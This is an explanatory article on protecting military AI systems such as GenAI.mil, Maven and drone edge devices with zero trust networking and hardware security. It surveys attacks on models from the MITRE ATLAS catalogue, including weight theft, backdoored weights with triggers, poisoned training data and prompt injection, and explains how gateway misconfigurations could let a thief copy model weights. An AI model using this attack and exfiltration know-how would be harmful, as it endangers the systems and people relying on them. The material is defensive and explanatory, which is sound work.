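# Zero trust and hardware protection for military AI systems

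## Where armed forces run AI and how it can be attacked

Military AI systems are computers that run machine-learning models for armed forces. Some are chat assistants for paperwork. Others sort intelligence and help commanders choose targets, or steer a drone in its last seconds of flight. An enemy would like to copy, corrupt or switch off what these systems hold, chiefly the model and the data that passes through it. Zero trust and hardware protection both defend against this. Zero trust is a security design in which a gateway checks each request, and no user, device or program is trusted just because of its place on the network. Hardware protection moves the most sensitive jobs, such as storing secret keys and checking which software starts, into chips that are harder to tamper with than ordinary programs. Most of the public documents on both are American. How much either one helps depends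 on where a model runs and who can get near it.

### Three settings

GenAI.mil is the US military's general-purpose AI assistant. The Department of Defense, which President Trump has rebranded the Department of War, opened the website to service members, civilian staff and contractors in December 2025. Google's Gemini was the first model on it, and versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok followed on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A senior official told a conference that by September, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had tried the site and about half a million used it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

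The work is mostly routine. The Department of War lists planning, policy, logistics and administration as uses for ChatGPT. All three assistants hold Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest grade for cloud services that handle sensitive but unclassified data. A spy would learn little from a single travel form but a good deal from half a million people's daily questions about planning and logistics.

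It is less clear how much the assistants can do on their own. Five months after the launch, the War Department counted hundreds of thousands of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by calling tools and other systems) on the site. Yet in September an official complained to Vincent about being unable to build agents there or give the assistant access to an email inbox (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Many of the agents counted may be fairly simple.

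The main classified example is the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform that the government owns and Palantir develops. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps, and officials say it processes about 6 million pages of text a day, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Until October 2026, the Marine Corps could use Maven only over SIPRNet, the military's network for secret material, and only some of its commands had a licence. Now every Marine command may use it on any network its people can access.

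Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war on Iran. That is roughly 340 a day, which leaves little time to notice that a model has gone subtly wrong. It is also hard for outsiders to know who is responsible for the system. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports asking Pentagon spokespersons in November who directed the Maven programme, but they would not confirm a name.

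Commercial models run inside Maven too, and the War Department has agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put their technology on classified networks (Impact Levels 6 and 7). But an official told Harper's conference that the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. The department has asked Congress to fund government-owned centres that contractors would operate.

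A model in a drone or vehicle runs on an edge device, a computer in the field that has no guarded building around it and must often work without a link to headquarters. In August 2026 Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer module for running AI, in the wreckage of a Russian drone that had picked its own target and killed three people. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reported that the drone's object-recognition software was unencrypted and still readable. The same month, ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia's New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) reported another Jetson in a new missile.

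Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, explain why edge devices are hard to protect. Strangers can get physical access to the hardware. Small processors and batteries limit how much encryption a device can run, unreliable connections make it harder to check identities or collect logs centrally, and firmware may go unpatched for long periods. Their cases are civilian, mostly cars, hospitals and factories. A weapon is more exposed because it is meant to end up in enemy territory.

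### What there is to protect

A model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. It can be written as *y = f(x; w)*, where *x* is the input, such as a frame of video, *y* is the output, such as "truck, 90 per cent", and *w* is the full set of weights. Training is the search for a good *w*. A program runs the function on examples from the training data, *D*, measures how wrong the outputs are, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. Inference is running the trained model on new input, normally with the weights fixed.

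Nearly all the expense of a model is in finding *w*. Copying *w* costs almost nothing, and whoever copies the file that holds it has the model. A language model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An image detector for a drone might have 10 million weights at one byte each, which takes up 10 megabytes, about as much as a few photographs.

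Weights can also carry secrets from the data used to train them. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a security framework from the American non-profit MITRE, states that if a model runs locally and does not change while it handles sensitive material, that exposure cannot make it leak the material later. If the model does change, for example through further training, its owner must treat the model itself as sensitive, because a series of well-chosen questions might extract the material. The Pentagon must therefore treat a model it tunes on secret reports as secret. This rule covers only the model, and saved conversations and logs can leak even if the weights have not changed.

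Security engineers group security failures into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. For a model, confidentiality means only authorized people can read its weights, training data, inputs and outputs. Integrity means the weights and data are the ones the owner approved, and the outputs are what the approved model would produce from input that hasn't been tampered with. Availability means the model answers in time to be useful, which may mean within a fraction of a second for a drone closing on a target.

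AI systems can become unavailable without an attack. In early 2026 the Pentagon came into dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude models were already deeply integrated into its classified systems, because the company wanted contract terms prohibiting mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and began replacing its models. A federal judge called the label "illegal and baseless" in August. In September the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, told Vincent that the replacement was about 90 per cent complete, and that relying on a single model had been a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute.

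### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

The defences rely on a few cryptographic tools. One is the hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the common SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing just one of a model's billions of weights gives a completely different one. Designers build these functions so that nobody can, in practice, make a second file with the same hash. A drone can therefore hash its model file at start-up and compare the result with the expected value.

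That check has a gap, because an intruder who can replace the model can probably also replace the expected hash next to it. Closing the gap requires keys. An encryption key is a number used to scramble or unscramble data. Symmetric encryption uses one secret key for both and is fast enough for very large files such as weights. Public-key cryptography uses pairs of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it.

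A digital signature combines a hash with a key pair. The supplier hashes the model file and uses the private key to compute a signature from that hash. The drone hashes the file it received and uses the supplier's public key to check that the signature matches. The check fails if anyone has altered the file or signed it with another key. A certificate shows the drone that the public key belongs to the supplier. It is a small file that ties a name to a public key, usually with an expiry date, and is signed by an authority whose own public key the drone already holds. The chain of signatures has to end at a key the drone accepts without proof, so an attacker who can replace that key can defeat every check that depends on it.

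A valid signature shows who signed a file and that it has not changed since, but not that the model was good when it was signed.

### Four attackers

It helps to sort attackers by the access they start with, because a defence that stops one may not touch another.

A remote intruder gets in over the network, through a software flaw, a stolen password or the ordinary query window. Kressel and colleagues warn that an outsider with permission to send a model questions can learn a good deal about its structure and behaviour from the replies. GenAI.mil is the most natural target of the three settings because it has so many users and sits on an unclassified network.

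An insider already has a valid account. With more than 100,000 people on Maven, the Pentagon has to assume that a few will be careless and that one or two may be hostile. For several threats, including the loss of a model and the exposure of sensitive data, *SAFE-AI* lists insiders as a risk that remains after access control is in place.

Suppliers provide the models, data, chips and updates. A supplier may be hostile, or an honest supplier may not know that an enemy has broken into its systems. Training a large language model costs so much that most organisations use one that somebody else trained. Kressel and colleagues write that these organisations have "little or no method" of judging the risk of running such a model. This applies to the Pentagon's classified networks as much as to any company.

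The threat particular to drones and vehicles is that an attacker may get hold of the device. The attacker can then take it to a lab and, with good instruments and plenty of time, read the storage or probe the chips. Some secrets leak through side channels, which are physical traces such as the power a processor draws while it uses a key. A gateway on a distant network cannot stop these attacks, so the model's protections must already be inside the device.

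These categories overlap in practice. An intruder with a stolen password looks like an insider, and hidden instructions in a text can make an honest user's AI assistant serve an outsider.

### The attacks

MITRE also keeps ATLAS, the standard catalogue of attacks on AI. It draws on real incidents and on demonstrations by researchers and by red teams, which attack a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses. *SAFE-AI* reprints a version that sorts the techniques under 14 tactics, the stages of an attack, from reconnaissance to final impact.

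*SAFE-AI* covers the same techniques from the defender's side. It divides a system into environment, platform, model and data, and selects controls for each threat, 100 in all, from the catalogue that US federal agencies already use. For example, it calls for protecting against the loss of a model by enforcing access permissions, giving each account only the access it needs, and turning off unneeded functions. When it came out in April 2025, the standards agency NIST had no catalogue of controls for AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft of NIST guidelines on AI and cybersecurity, followed that December.

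There are five main attacks on models and their data. The letters in the second column come from *y = f(x; w)*, except *D*, which stands for the training data.

| Attack | Target | What the attacker does | Main loss | Examples in ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | *w* | Copies the weights, or questions the model until the answers are enough to build a working imitation. | Confidentiality | Exfiltration via Cyber Means; Exfiltration via ML Inference API |
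| Altered weights | *w* | Changes the stored numbers so that the model fails in general, or only when a chosen trigger appears. | Integrity | Backdoor ML Model; Erode ML Model Integrity |
| Poisoned training data | *D* | Plants false examples in the training data so that the finished model has a fault built in. | Integrity | Poison Training Data |
| Hostile inputs | *x* | Gives a sound model an image or text designed to produce a wrong or harmful output. | Integrity | Evade ML Model; LLM Prompt Injection |
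| Denial of service | *f* | Swamps the model with requests or junk data so that it cannot answer in time. | Availability | Denial of ML Service; Spamming ML System with Chaff Data |

Hostile inputs differ from other attacks because they don't require a break-in. Sen and Dasgupta give the example of altered traffic signs that mislead a self-driving car. A soldier could try something similar on a drone with paint and netting, and every signature on the drone's software would still be valid. Kressel and colleagues admit that nobody knows all the ways to poison an AI system, so a poisoning attack may go undetected despite careful testing and monitoring.

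The ATLAS table has no entry named for captured hardware, which is a gap for military use. Sen and Dasgupta's own list of threats is a better guide here. It begins with tampering and side-channel attacks, and they identify the loss of keys as the harm. Capture also makes other attacks easier. Someone with a copy of the weights can test hostile inputs in private until one works, then use it against every other drone that carries the same model.

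## How a zero trust network decides each request

Zero trust is most useful for GenAI.mil and Maven because most attacks on them have to come over a network. How much a gateway can stop depends on where it sits in the network and what it checks.

### Why a wall around the network fails

The older way to protect a network is to guard its edge. Firewalls keep strangers out, and staff log in once to get past them. The U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* (2025) compares this to a wall around the whole network, with "free rein" for any user inside.

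The wall still helps against attackers on the internet. But as Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) explain in *Zero Trust Architecture* (NIST SP 800-207), it is much less useful against someone already inside, and it cannot protect people or devices outside it. An intruder can get in with just one stolen password or one unpatched server, then move from machine to machine until one of them holds something worth taking. Security engineers call this lateral movement, and Rose and colleagues count it among the biggest challenges for US federal agencies. On such a network, an intruder who hijacks a clerk's laptop may face no further barrier to the server that holds a targeting model's weights.

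Zero trust starts from the assumption that an intruder is already inside the network, which the NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) calls "assume breach". The Pentagon and its network agency, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), had an early version called "black core", which secured individual transactions instead of the network's edge. John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester.

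Rose and colleagues explain zero trust by comparing a network to an airport. Passengers go through one checkpoint, and then everyone in the departure area is treated as safe, even at gates where they have no business. A zero trust design moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each aircraft, to minimize the area where people can move without another check.

Their guide is for civilian, unclassified systems and does not bind the military, but *Zero Trust at Sea* (Croteau, Landis and Srinivasan, 2026) says the Pentagon's own zero trust reference architecture refers to it throughout.

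### From request to session

The design has few parts. A person, program or device wants to use a resource, such as a file or a model. In front of the resource stands a policy enforcement point, the gateway that lets requests through or blocks them. Behind the gateway is a policy decision point, which has two halves: a policy engine makes the decision and a policy administrator carries it out. A request goes through them like this:

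1. The user's software, or a web portal, passes the request to the enforcement point. The resource accepts no other connections, and an intruder who scans the network may not even find it.
2. The enforcement point forwards the request to the decision point. It uses the control plane, the channel for configuring and directing the system, which ordinary programs cannot reach directly.
3. The policy engine collects signals about the requester's identity, the device and the circumstances.
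4. The engine compares these with the policy for that resource, decides, and logs the decision.
5. If the answer is yes, the policy administrator tells the gateway to open an encrypted path between this requester and this resource, with a key or token for that session. If the answer is no, the path never exists.
6. Monitoring continues while the session is open. The administrator can pause it to make the user log in again, and closes it when the work is done, the time runs out or an alarm goes off.

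The identity signals include the account, its role and how the user logged in. The engine also checks whether the organisation issued the device, which software the device runs and whether it has the latest patches. Some hardware can also sign a report, called an attestation, of what it is running. Circumstances include the time, the place, the account's recent behaviour and news of current attacks.

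The engine can turn these signals into a decision in two ways. It can use a checklist and allow the request only if it passes every test. Or it can calculate a score, which can be written as *S = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + a₃s₃*, and allow the request if *S* is above a threshold *t*. Here *s₁*, *s₂* and *s₃* rate the identity, device and circumstances from 0 to 1, and each *a* is the importance the organisation gives the matching signal.

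Suppose the three signals count for 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and *t* is 0.75. A perfect login from a badly out-of-date laptop scores 0.7 and fails. A perfect login from a perfect laptop at three in the morning, from a country the user has never visited, scores 0.8 and passes. A score lets a strong signal make up for a weak one, which is convenient for something like a calendar but dangerous for a file of model weights. A checklist is safer for the few resources whose loss would be irreparable.

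The engine can evaluate each request alone or in light of earlier ones. Rose and colleagues give the example of a personnel clerk who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. If the clerk's account suddenly opens more than 100, an engine that tracks past behaviour can raise an alert, while one that evaluates each request separately would allow them all, because each is permitted on its own. Tracking behaviour requires storing more data about users and causes more interruptions for honest people with an unusual day's work.

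The Pentagon is not yet well equipped for this kind of judgement, because the signals an engine needs to weigh may reach it late or not at all. In November 2026 DISA sought a company to build a prototype of a new identity system, which it calls the "critical first layer" of the department's zero trust design. According to Mitchell (2026), in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*, the agency admits in its request for bids that the old authorisation models prevent the dynamic evaluation of identity attributes. It also complains of "severe latency" in FedHub, the tool that lets users work across the boundaries of their own service.

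In practice, a zero trust network doesn't always check every request, although people often describe it that way. Rose and colleagues would grant access for each session, and they accept that the check behind it may have happened "sometime recently". Chandramouli and Butcher (2023) explain in *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications*, a companion guide (SP 800-207A), that programs which call each other constantly would slow down too much if they proved their identity each time. Instead, they prove it when they connect, and the connection soon expires, in some configurations after 15 to 30 minutes.

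Even a session that short gives a computer time to copy a large model. Over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second, the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-weight model take less than two minutes to copy. A short session limits how long a thief can keep taking data, but it will not protect the weights if the session's rules let the thief read them.

The decision point is also a target. Rose and colleagues warn that an administrator who can edit its rules can open any resource, deliberately or by mistake, and that an intruder who takes over the policy administrator can do the same. Even read-only access to the rules helps an attacker, because they show which accounts are worth stealing. The recommended defence is to log and audit every configuration change.

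### Small zones and named programs

What the access rules allow matters more than how often the system checks them. The rules follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each account only the access its task needs. An account that only needs to read one file cannot change that file or read any other.

Microsegmentation applies the same principle to the network by dividing it into small zones, each with its own gateway, so that an intruder in one cannot move freely to the next. The traditional version uses lists of addresses. CISA (2025), the US government's civilian cyber agency, describes it as smaller zones with more detailed access rules that staff write and maintain by hand. These rules work as long as programs stay on the same machines, but in a modern data centre programs move constantly, so a rule that lets one address call another can soon refer to the wrong program.

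Chandramouli and Butcher propose giving each program its own identity, called a workload identity. Under SPIFFE, a standard for these identities, each program has a unique name in a short-lived certificate. When two programs connect, each checks the other's certificate before they exchange encrypted data. Access rules can then identify programs by name. In one of their examples, a rule lets an order-processing service contact an inventory service, wherever either is running. Another rule lets one service contact a second on a single port, use only the command for reading, and read only from a folder called "public".

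A small program called a sidecar proxy runs beside each application and enforces these rules on all its traffic. The proxy is separate from the application, so a bug in the application's code does not switch the rules off. Rules written with names are also much easier for a person to check for mistakes than rules written with numerical addresses.

Chandramouli and Butcher still keep the network rules, partly because regulators require them. Network rules and identity checks also protect against failures in each other. For example, if an engineer forgets to close a network path, a program without the right identity still can't gain access through it.

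Writing the rules is harder than enforcing them, because organisations often don't know which of their programs need to communicate with each other. Chandramouli and Butcher suggest monitoring traffic for a while and then allowing only the kinds of connections observed. Croteau and colleagues suggest the same for ships. The danger is that if an intruder is already copying files during the monitoring period, that copying will be treated as normal traffic and allowed.

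### An analyst and a thief

In an invented example, analysts on a secret network question a targeting model through a program called the dashboard. The model runs on a model server, which loads the weights from a storage server at startup. The policy has three rules, and the gateways block anything the rules do not allow.

| Who | May do | To what | On what conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts with a targeting role | Open | The dashboard | Smart card and PIN; patched, government-issued laptop |
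| The dashboard | Send questions | The model server | Valid certificate; a token from an analyst who has logged in |
| The model server | Read | The weights file | Valid certificate; only at start-up; only from its own zone |

An analyst logs in from her usual desk. The gateway checks her card, role and laptop, approves them, and opens a session with the dashboard. She asks the model which vehicles in last night's imagery look like missile launchers. The dashboard forwards the question with its own certificate and a token that identifies her, and the gateway in front of the model server checks both. The answer comes back the same way. She can't read the model's weights at any point, because no rule allows it and her work doesn't require it.

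Meanwhile an intruder has broken into the machine that runs the dashboard and stolen its service account, the identity a program uses in place of a human login. The certificate is genuine, the machine is on the right network and the hour is normal. On a network with only a perimeter defense, this would probably be enough to reach the storage server. Here the intruder's request to copy the weights file goes to the gateway in front of that server, and the policy engine looks for a rule that allows the request. The third rule covers only the model server, so the gateway refuses. The refused request is logged, and it should prompt an urgent response from a security team because no dashboard needs the weights file.

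The theft of the account still does harm. Rose and colleagues say that someone with valid credentials can use whatever the account may use. The intruder can therefore probably read the questions and answers that pass through the dashboard, but zero trust has protected everything the account may not use.

One careless edit to the policy would undo this protection. Rose and colleagues expect a period of tuning after a new system goes live, because errors in the policy will block some legitimate requests. If the server kept failing to load the model during that period, an engineer under pressure might replace the third rule with one that lets any program in the targeting project read anything in model storage. The model would then load, but the stolen dashboard account would also pass every check, and the gateway would set up an encrypted connection for the theft.

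A forgotten route around the gateway, such as a backup connection to the storage server, would have the same effect. Such routes seem to be common. In Help Net Security's *Where NSA zero trust guidance aligns with enterprise reality* (2026), an executive named Soby warns that many identities, including those of partners and programs, never pass through the company gateway. He wants each application to check requests itself. Soby works for a security vendor, but Rose and colleagues similarly argue that nobody should be able to reach a resource except through an enforcement point.

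Both mistakes are easy to test for. Chandramouli and Butcher note that rules based on identities are well suited to automatic testing. A nightly script could use the dashboard's identity to try to read the weights, once through the gateway and once bypassing it, and raise an alarm if either attempt works. The test has to keep running because the rules keep changing. In Bernstein (2026), *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust deadline*, experts commenting on the reported breach of Cloud One, an Air Force cloud platform, called zero trust a moving target.

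The thief would do better to steal the model server's own account, which must be able to read the weights. The third rule lets the server read the file only when it starts, so a request at any other time fails. The thief could wait for a restart, so another rule should control what leaves the zone. Chandramouli and Butcher describe an egress gateway for this purpose, which limits the outside systems each program may contact. Answers to analysts are a few kilobytes long, so an outgoing transfer of 140 gigabytes would be easy to notice. A drone's 10-megabyte image detector could leave undetected much more easily.

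### Data diodes and cross-domain solutions

The requests described so far stay within one network. The US military keeps unclassified, secret and top secret material on separate networks, but data still has to cross between them. Commercial satellite images and new AI models go up to the secret network, and target locations may have to come down to a drone or an ally.

A data diode carries data in only one direction. A typical one has a light source on the sending side, a light sensor on the receiving side and a single optical fibre between them. The receiving side has nothing that can send light back, so no software flaw or stolen password can make data flow the other way. An armed force can use one to bring images into a secret network with no risk that secrets leak out along the same line. However, the receiver cannot confirm receipt, so the sending side has to repeat data or add error-correcting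 codes, and its operators don't learn whether a file arrived. A diode also doesn't check content, so poisoned training images can pass through it.

Traffic from a secret network to an unclassified one needs inspection by a cross-domain solution, a guarded crossing between networks of different classification levels. It checks that the sender has permission, reads the file's classification label, scans the contents and often rebuilds the file in a simpler format to remove anything hidden. Some files also wait for a human reviewer. Target coordinates in a fixed format are easy to check, because each field can hold only a number within a known range. Free text from a chat assistant is harder. A model's weights are nearly impossible to check, because no filter can tell from 70 billion numbers whether someone could recover a secret report from them, so a model tuned on secret data has to stay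 on the secret network.

On the podcast Zero Trusts Given, Dr Taylor of US Special Operations Command argued that cross-domain solutions often undermine zero trust. The complaint makes sense, because separate networks are perimeters too, and a guard between them treats data according to where it comes from. Taylor would rather label each piece of data and check each person's right to it, which would make it easier to share some files with an ally and withhold others. But the people or programs that apply the labels can make mistakes, and a software gateway can have a flaw. For something like a targeting model's weights, physical separation still looks worth the inconvenience.

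Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, DISA's director, is responsible for defending SIPRNet. At a conference on November 20, 2026, he described a compromise for an Army corps commander who wants to share data quickly during a fight. *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanton refuses to let the commander's "dirty data" into SIPRNet. He would let the commander take the risk inside the corps's own area, where microsegmentation and enforcement points should contain it. Data leaving that area for the wider SIPRNet would have to cross a security appliance first.

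For an AI system, this could mean that a corps feeds unvetted drone video to its own copy of a model and acts on the results, while other users of SIPRNet see only what the appliance lets through. If someone has tampered with the video, the harm should be limited to the corps. The weak point is the appliance, which can check for malware or a wrong label but cannot detect a false target report that is correctly formatted.

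Stanton also said such a network is hard to run. He asked whether anyone in his audience had operated one, and listed the firewalls, network appliances, enforcement points and segments that someone has to configure. In a war, that person may be a tired 22-year-old in a tent, who could make the same kind of mistake as the engineer with the overbroad rule. He called it "a dream" to expect a combatant command, one of the military's top-level headquarters, to make all this work without a training programme. He wants to automate configuration changes because AI-assisted attackers move too fast for manual ones, but warned that the Pentagon's networks are too complicated for that until it standardises them.

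### When the link goes down

This process works only if the gateway can reach the decision point. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an attack, a surge in demand or a cloud provider's mistake can cut the connection, which could stop an entire organisation from working. They also found in 2020 that no vendor sold a complete system. Buyers combine several products, and the failure of one can cause others to fail in turn. NIST has since worked with companies including Amazon Web Services and Appgate on a practical guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, by Borchert, Howell and colleagues, though ships and platoons face problems that offices don't.

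Weather, damage or jamming can cut a ship's satellite link, and the ship's own mast can block the signal. *Low-overhead zero trust for communication and computation tasks in tactical edge networks*, a thesis from the University of Missouri, argues that zero trust designs developed for data centres do not suit units that lack a data centre's reliable networks and ample computing power. The US Marine Corps has the same worry about its AI tools, and in July 2026 it was looking at networks that would keep them running when the cloud goes down (Tucker, 2026, *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running*).

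The usual remedy is to put the decision point where the users are. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend a separate control plane for each cluster of machines, so that one failure does not stop every cluster. They add that many government systems must work this way because they have no outside connection. Croteau and colleagues at the US Naval Academy take this furthest in their plan for ships. Each major system, such as navigation or engineering, would have its own policy engine, policy administrator and gateways, with a command node under the captain above them. If battle damage cut the ship's network in two, each half could still decide requests.

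These local engines work from a copy of the policy. Campbell (2026), in *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture*, proposes a "mission policy store" for the rules and an "identity cache" for the people and devices a unit expects to deal with. These copies start to go out of date when the link drops. Headquarters changes its rules and the unit makes its own exceptions, so their access rules may differ by the time they reconnect. Croteau and colleagues call this policy drift.

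Credentials are a harder problem. Suppose headquarters cancels a stolen credential while the unit is out of contact. Let *L* be the time until the credential expires and *R* the time until the link returns. The thief can keep using the credential for *min(L, R)*, the shorter of the two. If *L* is shorter than *R*, an honest user with the same time left on a credential loses access after *L* and has to wait *R − L* for the link to return.

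If a ship is out of contact for 72 hours, 30-minute certificates limit a thief to half an hour of access but lock the crew out for the other 71.5 hours. With 30-day certificates, the crew keep their access throughout, but the thief has access for all three days. No value of *L* both stops the thief quickly and preserves the crew's access through a long outage. Expiry also depends on a reliable clock, which an enemy who can jam or fake satellite signals may be able to disrupt too.

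A ship can avoid this problem by issuing certificates on board. Short lifetimes then work without a link, and the captain can cancel a stolen credential as soon as the crew discover the theft. But a cancellation from headquarters still can't reach the ship until the link returns, and the local issuer becomes the most valuable thing on the ship to steal, since whoever controls it can create any identity the ship will accept. In February 2026, Lieutenant Colonel Benjamin Pimentel described a Marine Corps effort to connect front-line networks to the main ones and extend the main identity system to both (MeriTalk, 2026).

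A gateway will sometimes lack the current information needed to evaluate a request. It can then fail open, which means letting the request through, or fail closed, which means blocking it. The right choice depends on the resource. A weights store should fail closed, because a delay does less harm than the theft of a model. Failing closed is more dangerous for a ship's steering, because blocking a command at the wrong moment could sink the ship.

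Between these two extremes, a gateway might keep existing sessions open but refuse new ones, or let users read files but not change them. Croteau and colleagues propose that the engine combine whatever evidence is left, so that a sailor whose goggles block the face scanner can still get to work. If an officer is injured, the system could give a junior technician emergency rights for a critical repair. They would also tie rules to the phase of the voyage. An engine maker's technician who logs in from shore to install a patch could not change engine settings while the ship was manoeuvring, unless the captain issued a temporary override.

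Attackers could also steal any override, a problem Croteau and colleagues illustrate with a ship hijacking. If the system fails closed, the pirates cannot steer the ship, but they may hurt the crew until someone unlocks it. A physical switch that bypasses all the checks would help the crew in an emergency, but it would help the pirates just as much. Croteau and colleagues prefer to put the command node in the citadel, a strong room where the crew can lock themselves in and steer the ship. They admit that the same locks could obstruct a coast guard with a legal right to take control. Nobody has built their system yet, even in simulation, and the four cases they work through are thought experiments.

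Taylor thinks that on land, commanders at the front must be able to change security policy themselves as the situation changes. This fits with Stanton's corps commander, who may take risks that stay within the corps. It also means that the people writing exceptions to the policy will have the least time to think about them.

A drone in its last seconds of flight has no commander on board, so zero trust is reduced to a set of rules between programs. One program may read the camera, another may steer, and only a third may load a new model. These rules are still useful because they can stop a flaw in the radio software from reaching the autopilot. *The U.S. Navy's Cybersecurity Program Office (PMW 130) Leads the Charge* (Leister, 2024) reports that military and industry experts at a 2024 exercise backed zero trust for unmanned systems. But a drone that decides alone has to carry its own policy,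 identities and keys, so anyone who recovers the drone has them too.

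## The Pentagon's zero trust programme and the Cloud One breach

The US military is moving its networks to zero trust under the *DoD Zero Trust Strategy*, which the Department of Defense published in November 2022. The foreword opens with "Our adversaries are in our networks, exfiltrating our data". The department admitted that China and other state-backed attackers often got through its perimeter and then moved freely inside it. It gave itself until September 30, 2027, the end of fiscal 2027, to stop this.

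### Seven pillars and 152 activities

The strategy divides the work into seven areas, or pillars. The right-hand column below shows how each one applies to the hypothetical targeting model from the previous section.

| Pillar | What it covers | For the targeting model |
|---|---|---|
| User | Who someone is and what their role allows | The analyst's smart card and role |
| Device | Whether a machine is known and up to date | Her government laptop |
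| Application and workload | Programs and their identities | The dashboard and the model server |
| Data | Labelling, encrypting and tracking files | The weights, the training data and saved conversations |
| Network and environment | Dividing the network into small zones | The zone around the storage server |
| Automation and orchestration | Responding without waiting for a person | Cutting off the stolen dashboard account |
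| Visibility and analytics | Keeping logs and spotting odd behaviour | Noticing that a dashboard asked for the weights |

Data is the central pillar, and the other six exist largely to protect it. Together the pillars contain 45 capabilities, such as microsegmentation, which break down into 152 activities. The first 91 activities make up the "target level", the minimum that the department thinks it needs against known threats. The other 61 make up the "advanced level", due in fiscal 2032. The department wrote the strategy in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so few of the known threats involved language models, but it left its zero trust office free to change the target level later.

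The department also wants zero trust to give more people access. *DOD Releases Path to Cyber Security Through Zero Trust Architecture* (Lopez, 2022) lists data-sharing with partners among the aims, alongside containing intruders. One of the strategy's examples is a contractor abroad who works at odd hours and needs a sensitive network. Under the old rules an administrator might have blocked foreign logins at night, but zero trust lets the contractor in after passing the checks. This helps allies and suppliers, but it also helps someone with valid stolen credentials, because an unusual time and place can no longer count for much against a request.

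The deadlines depend on the type of system. In the table below, "operational technology" means computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and generators.

| Systems | Target level | Advanced level |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IT on unclassified and secret networks | 91 outcomes by the end of fiscal 2027 | 61 more by fiscal 2032 |
| Operational technology | 84 outcomes by the end of fiscal 2030 | 21 more by fiscal 2033 |
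| Weapon systems and critical infrastructure | Deadline not set as of December 2025 | Deadline not set as of December 2025 |

These figures come from DefenseScoop's *Pentagon plans to publish zero trust strategy 2.0 in early 2026* (2025). GenAI.mil and the secret-network version of Maven fall under the 2027 deadline. Their data centres' power and cooling systems would presumably count as operational technology, which has a deadline three years later. In 2028, an enemy who can't access a model might therefore still be able to shut it down by stopping the chillers.

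Randy Resnick, who was leading the zero trust office, told DefenseScoop's conference why physical equipment needs its own list. An office network can disconnect a suspicious machine and reconnect it later if the suspicion was wrong. Disconnecting a machine that controls water or power causes the disruption an attacker wants, which Resnick called "a denial of service on yourself." The same is true of disconnecting a weapon in use.

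Drones and vehicles that carry AI are the furthest behind. *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (Resnick, 2025) listed guidance for ordinary IT, operational technology and internet-connected devices as delivered, and guidance for weapon systems as coming "soon". *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* (Bernstein, 2026) reported that a year later the Pentagon was still working on how to secure old hardware. Old equipment may never be fully refitted, because the 2022 strategy accepts that some systems don't justify it and lets their owners apply for a waiver each year.

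A second version of the strategy should have settled some of this. In September 2025 Resnick expected it by December or January, according to MeriTalk. By December he estimated March 2026. As of early December 2026 there was no clear sign that the department had published it, so the 2022 document is still the best public guide to what the services must do.

### Ten months to go

In July 2025 the department ordered its components to carry out the strategy, through a directive called DTM 25-003. In January 2026 the NSA followed its primer with detailed implementation guidelines, which sort the 91 target activities into phases. The 14 activities in the discovery phase are mostly inventories of users, machines and files, since nobody can write access rules for things they don't know they have. The next 36 activities lay the foundations, and the last 41 connect the parts so that, for example,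 a warning about a laptop can change what its user may open.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the services have got, but the Air Force has been unusually frank about its problems. The Department of the Air Force's *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive* describes a meeting called to win senior leaders' support for the 2027 deadline. Attendees left with 21 action items and blamed slow progress partly on decision-making bottlenecks and "undefined criteria for completion".

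That last complaint matters because commands could use different standards to count the same activity as complete. If the activity is listing every program on the network, one command might count it when it has bought the scanning tool, and another only when the tool has found everything and somebody has checked. A service could therefore report all 91 activities complete in September 2027 and still have a storage server that no scan ever found, possibly the one that holds the model weights.

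Some of the foundational work is also late. The identity prototype that Mitchell described still had no builder in November 2026, less than 11 months before the deadline. The U.S. Army's *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an AI tool, built by Farhat Shah's team at an Army software centre, that is meant to speed up the transition considerably. The tool would need careful checking, because a mistake in an access rule does the same damage whether a person or a model made it.

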